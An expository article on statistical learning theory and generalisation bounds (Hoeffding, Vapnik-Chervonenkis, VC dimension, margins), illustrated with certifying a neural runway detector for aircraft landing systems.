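# Statistical learning theory and generalisation guarantees for neural perception

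## Sample error, true error and what a guarantee would say

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what a finite set of examples can establish about a rule learned from them. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations in Moscow in the 1960s. Its characteristic result is the generalisation bound, which holds with a stated probability and limits how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on the examples. The theory covers all kinds of learning machines, but it has a particular use for people who must judge whether a neural network is safe enough to read camera images in an aircraft or a car. Such a network is a perception component, the part of a system that turns images into a description of the scene, such as where a runway or pedestrian is.

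For ordinary software, engineers specify what the program must do with each kind of input, then show by review, testing and sometimes proof that the code does it. Nobody can write such a specification for camera images. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 different values, a number with more than 24,000 digits, and no known formula sorts those pictures into "runway" and "no runway". *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera-based landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean studied and flew with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that programmers could write a runway detector by hand, and did so before deep learning, but say it would be far less accurate than the landing system needs.

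Partial specifications do exist. A runway is a flat rectangle, and the equations of a perspective camera relate the aircraft's position to where that rectangle falls in the image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) used this geometry to design networks that estimate the aircraft's position with certifiable error bounds. These equations do not cover wet asphalt, low sun, or a straight road that looks like a runway from two miles out. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) still describe meeting aviation's safety requirements as "a major challenge". The FAA has kept working on it, and its *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a system at DAL A, the strictest of aviation's design assurance levels.

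Where the specification does not define the correct output, engineers rely on labelled images. Much therefore depends on how well a good score on those images predicts performance on new ones.

### One network, two errors

Take a network f that receives one image from a camera on an approaching aircraft and answers 1 for "runway" or 0 for "no runway". (Daedalean's detector draws boxes around runways. The yes-or-no version keeps the arithmetic short.)

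The theory starts from an input distribution, P, which is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y its correct label. P represents how often the aircraft will encounter each kind of image, for example many clear afternoons and few snowfields at dusk. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, divides the learning problem into a generator that produces inputs, a supervisor that supplies the correct answers and a learning machine that chooses from a set of functions. For the runway network, the routes, weather and camera together make up the generator, and the supervisor is whoever labels the images.

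Nobody knows P, and the theory does not require knowing it. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) stresses that P may have any shape. It may even include disagreement about labels. If careful annotators disagree about the same hazy picture, no function can be right every time. The theory does require that P stays the same and that each example comes from it independently of the others, a condition called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed).

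A loss function scores each answer. Here the loss is 0 when f(x) = y and 1 when it does not. Two averages of this loss then need keeping apart:

- The true error, R(f), is the average loss over the whole distribution P. With this loss it equals the probability that the network misjudges the next image from P. Other names for it are risk and out-of-sample error.
- The sample error, R̂(f), is the average loss on n particular examples: 30 mistakes on 1,000 images make a sample error of 3%. Other names are empirical risk and, on the training images, in-sample error.

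Anyone with the images can compute the sample error, but the error that matters in flight is the true error, which nobody can compute because P is unknown. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the sample error on the training set.

The hypothesis class, F, is the set of functions from which the learning algorithm picks f. For a neural network, the engineers fix an architecture, and F contains every function that some setting of its weights produces. The examples usually fall into three sets. The algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set. The developers compare candidate networks on the validation set, repeating the comparison as they make changes. They evaluate only the final network on the test set. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the use of the validation set needs control, because it becomes a second training set if developers consult it often enough.

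### Hoeffding's inequality, for one function fixed in advance

In the simplest case someone hands over a finished network, and only afterwards does anybody collect the images that will score it. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 then applies:

P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here f is the fixed function, n is the number of examples and ε (epsilon) is a tolerance that the user picks, such as 0.05 for five percentage points. The vertical bars mean that the inequality covers both overestimates and underestimates of the true error, which is why the exponential is multiplied by 2. The P on the left is a probability over the draw of the whole sample. If very many teams each collected n images from the same distribution, P would be the fraction of teams whose sample error was ε or more away from the true error. The right-hand side is an upper bound on that fraction.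 The inequality requires the losses to be independent and to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the network makes 30 mistakes on the 1,000 fresh images, a sample error of 3%. With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2 exp(−5), or about 1.3%. The true error is therefore below 8%, unless this sample is one of the at most 1.3% whose error differs from the true error by 0.05 or more. To halve ε at the same level of risk, the team needs four times as many images. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, the number of weights in the network, or any property of P.

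It is often handier to choose the risk first. Write δ (delta) for the allowed probability of a misleading sample, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the tolerance:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, by Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, use a pedestrian detector as their example. A footnote to their version of the inequality explains that "fixed" means f must be chosen before seeing the data. A trained network fails that condition on its own training set, because the training images determined which function it became.

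### What happens when the data pick the function

An extreme case from von Luxburg and Schölkopf can be adapted to runway detection. Suppose the network is a lookup table that stores every training image with its label and answers "runway" for any other image. Its sample error on the training set is zero. If half the images from P show no runway, and new images almost never repeat old ones, its true error is 50%. A developer who applied Hoeffding's inequality to the training score would conclude, with high confidence, that the table is nearly perfect.

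Even if nobody would build such a table, selection does the same damage without any memorising, as an example with a few coins shows.

If 1,000 classifiers each ignore the picture and toss their own fair coin, each has a true error of exactly 50%, whatever P is. When all of them are scored on the same 20 labelled images, each has a 1,351 in 1,048,576 chance, or about 0.13%, of getting 17 or more right. This is well within the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. The one-sided form, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives beside the two-sided one, drops the factor 2 and allows up to 0.74%.

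But a developer might score all 1,000 classifiers and keep the best. The chance that none of them gets 17 or more of the 20 images right is (1 − 0.00129)^1,000, or about 28%. So with a probability of about 72%, at least one does, and the developer can present a runway detector with a sample error of 15% or less, although its true error is still 50%.

Each of the 1,000 inequalities is true, but a statement about each classifier separately does not carry over to the classifier that won. Gerchinovitz and colleagues explain why. Each inequality fails on a set of unlucky samples with probability at most δ, but different classifiers can have different unlucky samples, so with K classifiers the chance that at least one inequality fails can be as high as Kδ. This increase is modest for a developer who compares ten finished networks on a validation set. But training uses the sample to select among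 all possible settings of the weights, even though it does not test them one by one. If the weights are real numbers, K is infinite and Kδ gives no useful bound.

### The problem Vapnik and Chervonenkis posed

Vapnik (born 1936) and Chervonenkis (1938–2014) encountered this difficulty before there were large neural networks. The Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik* records that both joined Lerner's laboratory there in the early 1960s and worked on pattern recognition, teaching a machine to sort objects into classes.

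Their first version of the problem did not involve probability. According to *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015), in autumn 1962 they imagined a list of N decision rules, one of which a teacher is secretly using. The machine sees examples that the teacher has classified and eliminates every rule that disagrees. They hoped to show that a well-chosen sequence of roughly log N examples would leave only the true rule, but a small counterexample showed that this is not always possible. It has N − 1 objects and N rules. Each of the first N − 1 rules puts a different object in class I and the rest in class II, while the last rule puts every object in class II. If the teacher uses the last rule, each example eliminates at most one other rule, so the machine has to see every object.

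In March 1963 they changed the problem so that examples came independently from an unknown but constant distribution. The machine no longer had to find the true rule, only one that errs with probability below some small κ, and the method could fail with some small probability η. With N possible rules, about (ln N − ln η)/κ examples suffice. For a million rules, with κ and η both at 1%, that is roughly 1,840 examples. In the later bounds, ε plays the role of κ, which allows for a slightly wrong rule, and δ plays the role of η, which allows for a misleading sample.

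The formula still applied only to a finite N, and even a straight-line boundary between two classes can lie in infinitely many positions. In the summer of 1965, Ya. I. Khurgin and his student Loginov argued that, with no restriction on the rules, about 300 observations are enough to get within 10% of the best achievable error and about 10,000 to get within 1%. Figures of that size are reasonable for a single fixed rule. As Chervonenkis recalls it, Khurgin argued that the estimate holds for any rule and therefore for all of them at once. Chervonenkis answered that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis at random in Moscow may be one in 100,000, but it is much higher in a venereal clinic, and looking for the best rule is like going to the clinic. As in the coin-flip example, searching for the best score on the sample leads to rules whose scores are unusual.

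Khurgin also complained that his opponents were "demanding uniform convergence", and they agreed that they were. Uniform convergence means that sample error comes close to true error for every function in the class at once, and therefore for whichever one the algorithm picks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft solution in July 1966 and announced it in a three-page note in 1968. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) places "the true beginnings" of the field in that note. The proofs followed in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971), which poses the problem as estimating the probabilities of a whole class of events from a single sample. For the runway network, each setting of the weights defines one event, which is that the network with those weights gets the image wrong. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count K with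 a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce on a sample. They proved that a single number, now known as the VC dimension, controls how fast that measure can grow with the size of the sample.

### Reading a generalisation bound aloud

The result, in its general form, looks like this:

P( R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee resembles Hoeffding's inequality solved for ε, except that f is chosen by the algorithm after looking at the sample rather than fixed in advance. This requires a larger ε, which shrinks as n grows and rises as δ falls. In the classical bounds, ε also rises with the richness of the hypothesis class.

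Suppose ε = 0.03, δ = 0.01 and the training error is 1%. If the training images were drawn independently from P, the guarantee means that the trained network is wrong on at most 4% of the images P produces, unless the training set was a misleading one. The probability of drawing a misleading training set is at most 1%.

The 4% in that sentence is an average over P, so it does not guarantee a correct answer on any individual image. If 3% of the images come from snow-covered airfields, the network may fail on every one of them and still meet the bound. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the theory as concerned with guarantees "on all points of the input space" and mention a probabilistic setting in a parenthesis. That qualification matters because the quantity in their equation is an expected value. The counterexample of 1962 shows why examples alone cannot give a stronger guarantee, because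 a rule that errs on a single object can be ruled out only by showing the machine that object. A pilot on final approach in snow therefore cannot use the bound to determine whether the network is right about the current image.

The δ describes the procedure of drawing a sample and training on it, before anyone has done so. Once the images have been collected, they either misrepresent P by more than the tolerance or they do not, and we cannot tell which from the bound. Gerchinovitz and colleagues aptly write that "we 'bet'" that our sample is not among the problematic ones. A δ of 0.01 makes the odds on that bet good, but it does not make the 4% certain for this particular network.

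A network can have a small gap between its sample error and its true error and still perform badly. A coin-flipping classifier, fixed in advance and scored on many thousands of images, has a sample error very close to its true error, and both are about 50%. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf make this point when they define generalisation, saying that a classifier generalises well if its sample error is a reliable estimate of its true error, whether that error is high or low.

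All of this also assumes that the pictures taken in flight come from the same distribution P as the training pictures. Gerchinovitz and colleagues call this assumption, along with independence, "strong". If a team photographs its runways only on summer mornings, the bound doesn't cover pictures taken at other times of day or year.

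## The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound, step by step

A useful generalisation bound gives a value for ε that holds for whichever function training picks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found one by replacing an infinite class of functions with a finite list and showing that the list is short. Their proof uses little more than Hoeffding's inequality and careful counting.

### A finite class

Suppose the class F contains only K functions. The union bound, which is the rule behind the earlier figure of Kδ, adds up their separate probabilities of a misleading sample. With Hoeffding's limit for each function, that gives

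P( some f in F has |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2K exp(−2nε²)

and solving for the tolerance at a chosen δ gives

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

K appears only inside a logarithm, so ε grows slowly as the list gets longer. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.014 for a single function, 0.017 for ten and 0.030 for a million. A team can pick the best of a million candidates and still trust its score to within three percentage points, provided it fixed the list before seeing the images. For the 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers scored on 20 images, the formula gives ε = 0.51, which is wide enough to allow for the winner's true error of 50%.

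A computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits, so every class of classifiers it can run is finite. A classifier with 11 weights of 32 bits has at most 2^352 settings, and the formula gives 0.11 for 10,000 images. Switching to 64-bit weights raises this figure to 0.16, although the classifiers hardly change. The count K is therefore a poor measure of what a class can do.

### A second sample in place of the true error

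Many functions in an infinite class give the same answers on every image in a given sample, so their sample errors are identical. They cannot be treated as one function, because their true errors depend on all the images that P can produce and can still differ. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by comparing a function's error on the sample with its error on another sample, instead of with its true error.

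Imagine that the team draws n more labelled images from P, independently of the first n. Nobody has to collect them. They exist only in the proof, which is why von Luxburg and Schölkopf and others speak of a "ghost sample". Write R̂′(f) for the error of f on these images. As long as nε² is at least 2,

P( some f has |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 P( some f has |R̂(f) − R̂′(f)| > ε/2 )

To see why, suppose the first sample is misleading, so that the sample error of some function f₀ is more than ε away from its true error. The choice of f₀ didn't depend on the ghost images, so we can treat f₀ as fixed in advance when we measure its error on them. By Chebyshev's inequality, this ghost error differs from the true error by more than ε/2 with probability at most 1/(nε²), which is at most one half. When the ghost error is within ε/2 of the true error, the two sample errors must differ by more than ε/2.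 This happens at least half the time when the first sample is misleading, which gives the factor 2.

The right-hand side now involves only 2n images, and a class of yes-or-no functions can label 2n images in at most 2^(2n) ways. We can treat functions that give all these images the same labels as one function, so we only have to consider a finite number of cases even though the class is infinite.

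The remaining step is to bound the probability that the two errors differ by ε/2 or more for a single entry on the list. Vapnik and Chervonenkis pooled the 2n images and considered every way of splitting them into two halves. Suppose a function misjudges 600 of 20,000 pooled images. A random split puts about 300 of the mistakes in each half, and fewer than one split in 10,000 is as uneven as 350 to 250. In general, the two errors differ by ε/2 or more in at most a fraction 2 exp(−ε²n/8) of the splits. This step requires every split to be equally likely, which is true when all the images come independently from the same P.

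### Counting labellings

A list of 2^(2n) labellings is still too long. Each extra image multiplies its length by four but shrinks the exponential by a factor of at most e^(1/8), about 1.13, so their product grows with n and the bound gets worse as data are added. The argument works only for classes that cannot produce all 2^(2n) labellings.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined the growth function N(n) as the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any n inputs. (Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call it the shattering coefficient.) Suppose the class consists of classifiers that answer "runway" whenever a picture's average brightness is at most some threshold a. If n pictures are sorted by brightness, the threshold can fall in n + 1 places, so N(n) = n + 1. On 20,000 pictures this class can produce 20,001 labellings out of a possible 2^20,000, a number with 6,021 digits.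 Vapnik and Chervonenkis also consider the class of all open subsets of an interval, which can pick out any subset of any n points and so has the largest possible growth function, N(n) = 2^n.

Linear classifiers fall in between, and the 1971 paper counts their labellings by looking at the space of weights. Suppose each image has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier answers "runway" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least 1. In a plane with axes w₁ and w₂, each image becomes a line that separates the weights that label it "runway" from those that label it "no runway". The lines for several images cut the plane into cells, and all the weights inside a cell produce the same labelling, so the number of labellings is the number of cells.

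One line divides the plane into two cells, two lines into at most four, and three into at most seven. The nth line crosses at most n − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into at most n pieces, and each piece splits an existing cell in two. With 100 images the plane therefore has at most 5,051 cells, compared with roughly 10^30 conceivable labellings.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension, h, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If it shatters sets of every size, the VC dimension is infinite.

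The standard example is the class of straight lines in the plane, where the classifier can choose any line and which side of it counts as "runway". Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings. Two of these give all three points the same label, and a line that passes outside the triangle can produce either. Each of the other six gives one corner a different label from the other two, and a line can separate that corner from them. Lines can therefore produce all eight labellings, which means they shatter these three points.

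Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from the other three. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If three of the points lie in a row, no line separates the middle one from the two on either side. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, even though lines cannot shatter three points in a row, because the definition requires only one set of three points that they can shatter. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) proves more generally that flat boundaries in a space of d features have VC dimension d + 1.

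Those boundaries also have d + 1 adjustable weights, so their VC dimension equals their number of parameters. The lecture notes *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* give this equality as a rule of thumb that is "not always true". Burges repeats a counterexample by E. Levin and J. S. Denker with a single parameter α, in which the classifier labels a number x "yes" when sin(αx) is positive and "no" otherwise. With α = π, the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are all labelled "yes". Adding 10π to α changes the label of 0.1 alone, adding 100π changes only that of 0.01, and adding 1,000π changes only that of 0.001. So α = 1,011π gives "no, yes, no". Each label is set by one digit of α/π, and the same construction works for any number of points, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

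### From 2^n to a polynomial

The VC dimension tells us when the growth function first falls short of 2^n. It is not obvious that this should restrain it much afterwards. A class that misses one labelling of four points might still produce nearly all labellings of 10,000. The Sauer-Shelah lemma excludes this. For a class of VC dimension h,

N(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,h) ≤ (en/h)^h

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n, and the last step needs n to be at least h. From that point on, the growth function is at most a polynomial of degree h. Nothing grows at a rate in between, such as 2^√n.

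The proof removes one point at a time. Of the labellings that the class produces on the first n − 1 points, suppose that a allow only one label for the last point and b allow both. The class then produces a + 2b labellings on all n points, which is (a + b) + b. Here a + b is the number of labellings on the first n − 1 points. If the b labellings shattered any h of those points, the class would shatter h + 1 points, because each of the b labellings allows both labels for the last point. This would exceed the class's VC dimension, h. So b is no larger than the maximum count for a class of VC dimension h − 1 on n − 1 points. Repeating the step until no points remain yields the sum above. The same recurrence gives the number of cells in the plane of weights.

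For four points in the plane labelled by lines, the lemma gives an upper bound of 15 labellings, and the true number is 14. The version Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 has the exponent h + 1 instead of h. Norbert Sauer published the sharper version in 1972, and Bottou reports that it is the best possible. Sauer got the question from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bottou suspects the question reached Erdős's circle through the 1968 announcement, though he says this cannot be established with certainty.

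### The bound with numbers in it

Multiplying the factor 2 from the ghost sample, the N(2n) entries on the list and the 2 exp(−ε²n/8) for each entry gives the theorem of 1971:

P( some f in F has |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε ) ≤ 4 N(2n) exp(−ε²n/8)

If h is finite, N(2n) grows like a power of n while the exponential falls much faster, so the right-hand side goes to zero. Vapnik later improved the constant in the exponent. In the form that Burges quotes from Vapnik's 1995 book, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

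R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(δ/4)) / n )

Suppose a linear classifier decides "runway" or "no runway" from 10 image features that engineers chose in advance, such as the average brightness or the number of long straight edges. Its VC dimension h is 11. With n = 10,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the term h(ln(2n/h) + 1) is 11 × 8.51, or 93.6, and −ln(δ/4) is 4.4. Their sum divided by 10,000 is 0.0098, whose square root is 0.099. If the classifier gets 2% of the training images wrong, its true error is at most about 12%, with at least 95% probability over the random draw of training images. The 1971 inequality, with the same growth estimate, gives 0.28 instead of 0.099, and it would need more than eight times as much data to reach 0.099.

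Raising the confidence by lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million increases the gap term only from 0.099 to 0.104, because δ, like K earlier, appears inside a logarithm. Raising the capacity increases the gap term far more, as this table for δ = 0.05 shows.

| VC dimension | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.27 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
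| 100 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.093 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.093 |

The gap depends almost entirely on the number of examples per unit of VC dimension. Burges calculates that at n = 10,000 the term passes 1 once h exceeds 0.37n, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot be above 100%. The team would need about 1.5 million images to bring the term down to 0.01 for the 10-feature classifier. For a single function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same tolerance with about 18,400 images.

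The bound can be very loose, even for a classifier built to generalise as badly as possible. Burges tried to break it with a "notebook classifier", which stores the labels of the first m training examples and gives one constant answer for everything else. Its VC dimension is m. Suppose it stores 1,000 labels from 10,000 training examples, with classes of equal size. It misclassifies half of the 9,000 examples it did not store, so its sample error is 45% and its true error is 50%. The gap between them is 0.05, while the bound allows 0.63.

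Vapnik calls the right-hand side of the bound the "guaranteed risk". Burges objects that it is a bound on a risk rather than a risk, and that it holds only with a certain probability "and so is not guaranteed". Burges's wording is safer to use in a safety argument that cites the figure.

### When minimising the sample error works

The bound applies to any function in the class, however the algorithm arrived at it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also studied empirical risk minimisation, the method of picking the function with the lowest sample error. In *Consistency of Learning Processes*, Vapnik (1995) aims to describe exactly when a machine that learns this way can generalise.

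The method is consistent if, as n grows, both the true error and the sample error of the chosen function approach the lowest true error available in the class. The key theorem, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1989, covers bounded losses. It states that empirical risk minimisation is consistent if and only if, for every ε > 0,

P( some f in F has R(f) − R̂(f) > ε ) → 0 as n grows

This is one-sided uniform convergence. The vertical bars have gone because only functions that look better than they are can mislead the method.

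Half of the theorem takes a few lines, which Niu, Huang and Chen, in *Basic statistical learning*, write out. Let f* be the best function in the class and fₙ the one that the method picks. Since fₙ has the lowest sample error, R̂(fₙ) ≤ R̂(f*), and so

R(fₙ) − R(f*) ≤ [R(fₙ) − R̂(fₙ)] + [R̂(f*) − R(f*)]

The second bracket concerns a single function that does not depend on the sample, so it shrinks by the ordinary law of large numbers. The first bracket shrinks if one-sided uniform convergence holds. So uniform convergence is sufficient for consistency.

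Uniform convergence is also necessary for consistency, but only under a stricter definition of consistency, as Veganzones's lecture slides *Consistency and bounds on the rate of convergence for ERM methods* explain. Suppose empirical risk minimisation is inconsistent for some class of functions, and we add one function whose loss is lower than that of every other function on every input. The method will then always pick the added function, which also has the lowest true error, so it becomes consistent even though uniform convergence still fails for the rest of the class. The stricter definition excludes such cases by requiring that, for any threshold c, the lowest sample error among the functions whose true error exceeds c approaches the lowest true error among them.

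Vapnik concludes in his 1999 overview that any analysis of empirical risk minimisation must be a worst-case analysis, because the worst function in the class determines whether the method is consistent. This conclusion applies only to that method in the limit of unlimited data, so a network from a very rich class may still perform well, and other methods may still succeed on such a class. Burges points out that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, has infinite VC dimension but often performs well. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf cite Stone's 1977 proof that a majority vote among the k nearest training examples approaches the best possible error for every distribution, if k grows with n but more slowly.

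The necessary condition also depends on whether P is given. Let N be the number of labellings that the class produces on a random sample of size n. For a particular P, two-sided uniform convergence holds exactly when the average of ln N over samples grows more slowly than n. If P produced only 50 distinct images, N could never exceed 2^50, so even the richest class would satisfy the condition. If the method has to work for every P, the average is replaced by the maximum over all samples. Writing N(n) for the largest N on any sample of size n, the condition becomes that ln N(n)/n goes to zero, which by the Sauer-Shelah lemma happens exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Vapnik (2020), in *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, writes that we can minimise the true error using data "if and only if" the VC dimension is finite. This claim is too strong unless it names the method and specifies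 that the guarantee must hold for every distribution.

### How many examples any algorithm needs

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm could avoid the dependence on h. For a guarantee that covers every distribution, it cannot.

Take a class of VC dimension h and a set of h images that it shatters. Let P be the uniform distribution over these images, and fix the correct label of each one by a fair coin toss. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a function that gets every label right. Let any algorithm learn from h/2 examples. It sees at most half of the images, and their labels give no information about the rest, so it is wrong on each unseen image with probability one half. Its expected error is therefore at least 25%. This is an average over all possible outcomes of the coin tosses, so for at least one set of labels the algorithm's expected error is at least 25%. With the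 images labelled that way, the algorithm needs more than h/2 examples to bring its expected error below 25%.

A small change to P shows how the number of examples needed grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. Let P produce one of the h images most of the time and split a probability of 8ε evenly among the other h − 1. A sample of (h − 1)/(16ε) examples then contains on average (h − 1)/2 draws of these rare images, so on average at least half of them remain unseen. The unseen images have an average total probability of at least 4ε, and guesses on them are wrong half the time, so the expected error is at least 2ε. The number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to h/ε.

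Learning from noisy labels takes even more examples. Suppose each of the h images is labelled "runway" with a probability slightly above or below one half, by an amount proportional to ε. Determining whether the probability for one image is above or below one half takes on the order of 1/ε² labels of that image. There are h images, so any algorithm needs on the order of h/ε² examples to come within ε of the best function. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound gives the same number, up to a logarithm and a constant.

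The constants are not small, and the distributions in these arguments are chosen to make learning as hard as possible. Real pictures of runways resemble one another, so the label on one gives a lot of information about the label on the next. A given team may therefore need fewer than h examples for its own camera, but the lower bounds show that a team that claims this must rely on some property of its distribution or trained function that the VC dimension does not capture.

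### Choosing the class along with the function

A richer class lets the algorithm reach a lower sample error but raises h, which increases the gap term. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation balances these two terms of the bound. Before training, the team arranges its functions into nested classes F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ F₃ ⊂ …, each with a larger VC dimension than the one before. It then trains one classifier in each class and keeps the one with the lowest sum of sample error and gap term.

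Suppose the runway team has ranked 1,000 features before looking at any data and trains linear classifiers on the top 10, the top 100 and all 1,000. With 10,000 images, their training errors are 12%, 4% and 1%. Adding the gap terms of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.63 gives bounds of 0.22, 0.29 and 0.64, so the team keeps the 10-feature classifier even though it has the highest training error. With a million images and the same training errors, the bounds would be 0.13, 0.07 and 0.10, and the team would choose the 100-feature classifier. Since the team now relies on three bounds at once, it should give each a third of its δ, which changes these figures by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

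Vapnik recommends the procedure for small samples, meaning fewer than about 20 examples per unit of VC dimension. He also cites a proof that it converges to the best possible solution for every distribution. In any one case, though, it can choose the wrong machine because it compares only upper limits on error. Burges warns that a machine with a higher VC dimension and the same training error may still be the better one. He uses the bound as a guide to choosing a machine and leaves the final judgement to experiment.

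### Margins and support vector machines

In these nested classes, capacity still rises with the number of features. The margin argument removes that dependence. The margin, ρ, of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose all the examples lie within a distance R of the origin, and consider only boundaries through the origin that keep every example at least ρ away. The argument bounds the number of points that such boundaries can shatter.

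Let x₁ to x_k be points that they shatter, and give each a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. For every choice of labels there is a direction w of length 1 with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ ρ for all i. Adding these k inequalities shows that the vector y₁x₁ + … + y_kx_k has length at least kρ. Now choose the labels by tossing coins. The cross terms cancel on average, so the expected squared length of that vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most kR². Since every choice of labels gives a squared length of at least k²ρ², we get k²ρ² ≤ kR², or

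k ≤ R²/ρ²

The argument does not use the number of features. With R = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the boundaries can shatter at most 100 points, whether the data have 200 features or a billion. Niu and colleagues state this version of the bound. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a version for boundaries anywhere in d dimensions, where the VC dimension is at most min(d, 4R²/ρ²) + 1.

Support vector machines apply this idea by finding, among all the flat boundaries that separate the two classes of training examples, the one with the largest margin. The examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position, and removing any of the others would not move it. When no flat boundary separates the classes, the algorithm allows some examples to violate the margin but penalises each violation.

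Flat boundaries on raw pixels are seldom good enough, so the method first maps each input into a much larger space of features, such as all products of up to five input values. Vapnik notes that for 200 inputs this space has about a billion dimensions. The algorithm never has to compute coordinates in this space, because it needs only the inner products between pairs of examples, which it can get from a simple function of the original inputs called a kernel. A bound based on the number of parameters would be useless for such a classifier, but its capacity may be quite small when measured by its margin.

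However, this reasoning violates the VC theorem's requirement that the class be chosen before seeing the data, because a team learns its margin only by training. If the team measures a margin of 0.1 and then puts h = 100 into the formula, it has used the data to choose the class. Burges acknowledged in 1998 that no theory yet showed that good performance was "guaranteed" for support vector machines.

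Later results close the gap by counting differently. In the margin bound that von Luxburg and Schölkopf present, the team picks ρ first, and the sample error gives way to ν(f), the fraction of training examples that are misclassified or closer than ρ to the boundary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ ν(f) + √( (c/n) · ( (R²/ρ²)(ln n)² + ln(1/δ) ) )

The dimension again does not appear in the bound, and the theorem states only that c is a universal constant, without giving its value. In this form the bound explains why a classifier with a billion weights can generalise, but a team could not use it to calculate a figure for a certification file.

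*Crash course on learning theory, part 1* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how well linear functions with weights of length at most 1 can match random labels on inputs of length at most 1. This measure, the Rademacher complexity, is at most 2/√n for n examples in any number of dimensions, or 0.02 for 10,000 examples. It yields bounds for losses that change gradually with the classifier's output, but these don't carry over directly to the 0-1 loss, which jumps between 0 and 1.

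### What the theorem assumes

The bound still requires an i.i.d. sample from the distribution encountered in use. Its proof relies on this assumption twice, in the ghost-sample step and when the images are randomly split into halves.

The inequality requires a bounded loss. The loss is bounded for right-or-wrong answers, but not for every perception task. If the network estimates the distance to the runway and the loss is the error in metres, a huge error on one image in a million can dominate the true average and be missing from the sample. Vapnik observes that no inequality of this kind is possible for unbounded losses without further information, so his version for them assumes something about how often very large losses occur. A team can avoid this assumption by capping the loss, say at 500 metres, but the guarantee then covers only the capped loss.

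The class must be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Suppose the engineers had picked the 10 features in the example from a list of 1,000 after seeing which ones worked on the training images. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 such choices, and a union bound over all of them raises the gap term from 0.099 to 0.123. That increase is tolerable, but the team would know to include it only if they had kept a record of what they tried.

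Like Hoeffding's inequality, the theorem requires no knowledge of P. The class need not contain a perfect function, and the algorithm need not find the best one, because the bound holds for every function in the class at once. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf also see the theorem's generality across distributions as a weakness, since a bound that holds for the worst distribution is often loose for the one at hand. Vapnik describes a sharper bound for cases where the possible distributions can be narrowed down, but it uses a version of the growth function that, as he wrote in 1999, the theory provides no method to evaluate.

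## What the classical bounds say about deep networks

Applying the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) bound to a neural network requires the network's VC dimension. For a linear classifier, this is the number of weights. A deep network's VC dimension can be much larger than its number of weights, because each layer works on the outputs of the layers before it.

Most networks that read images use ReLU units (rectified linear units). Such a unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension h of any ReLU network with W weights and L layers satisfies

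c · W·L·log(W/L) ≤ h ≤ C · W·L·log W

where c and C are constants. The two limits grow at the same rate unless a network has almost as many layers as weights, which no practical network does.

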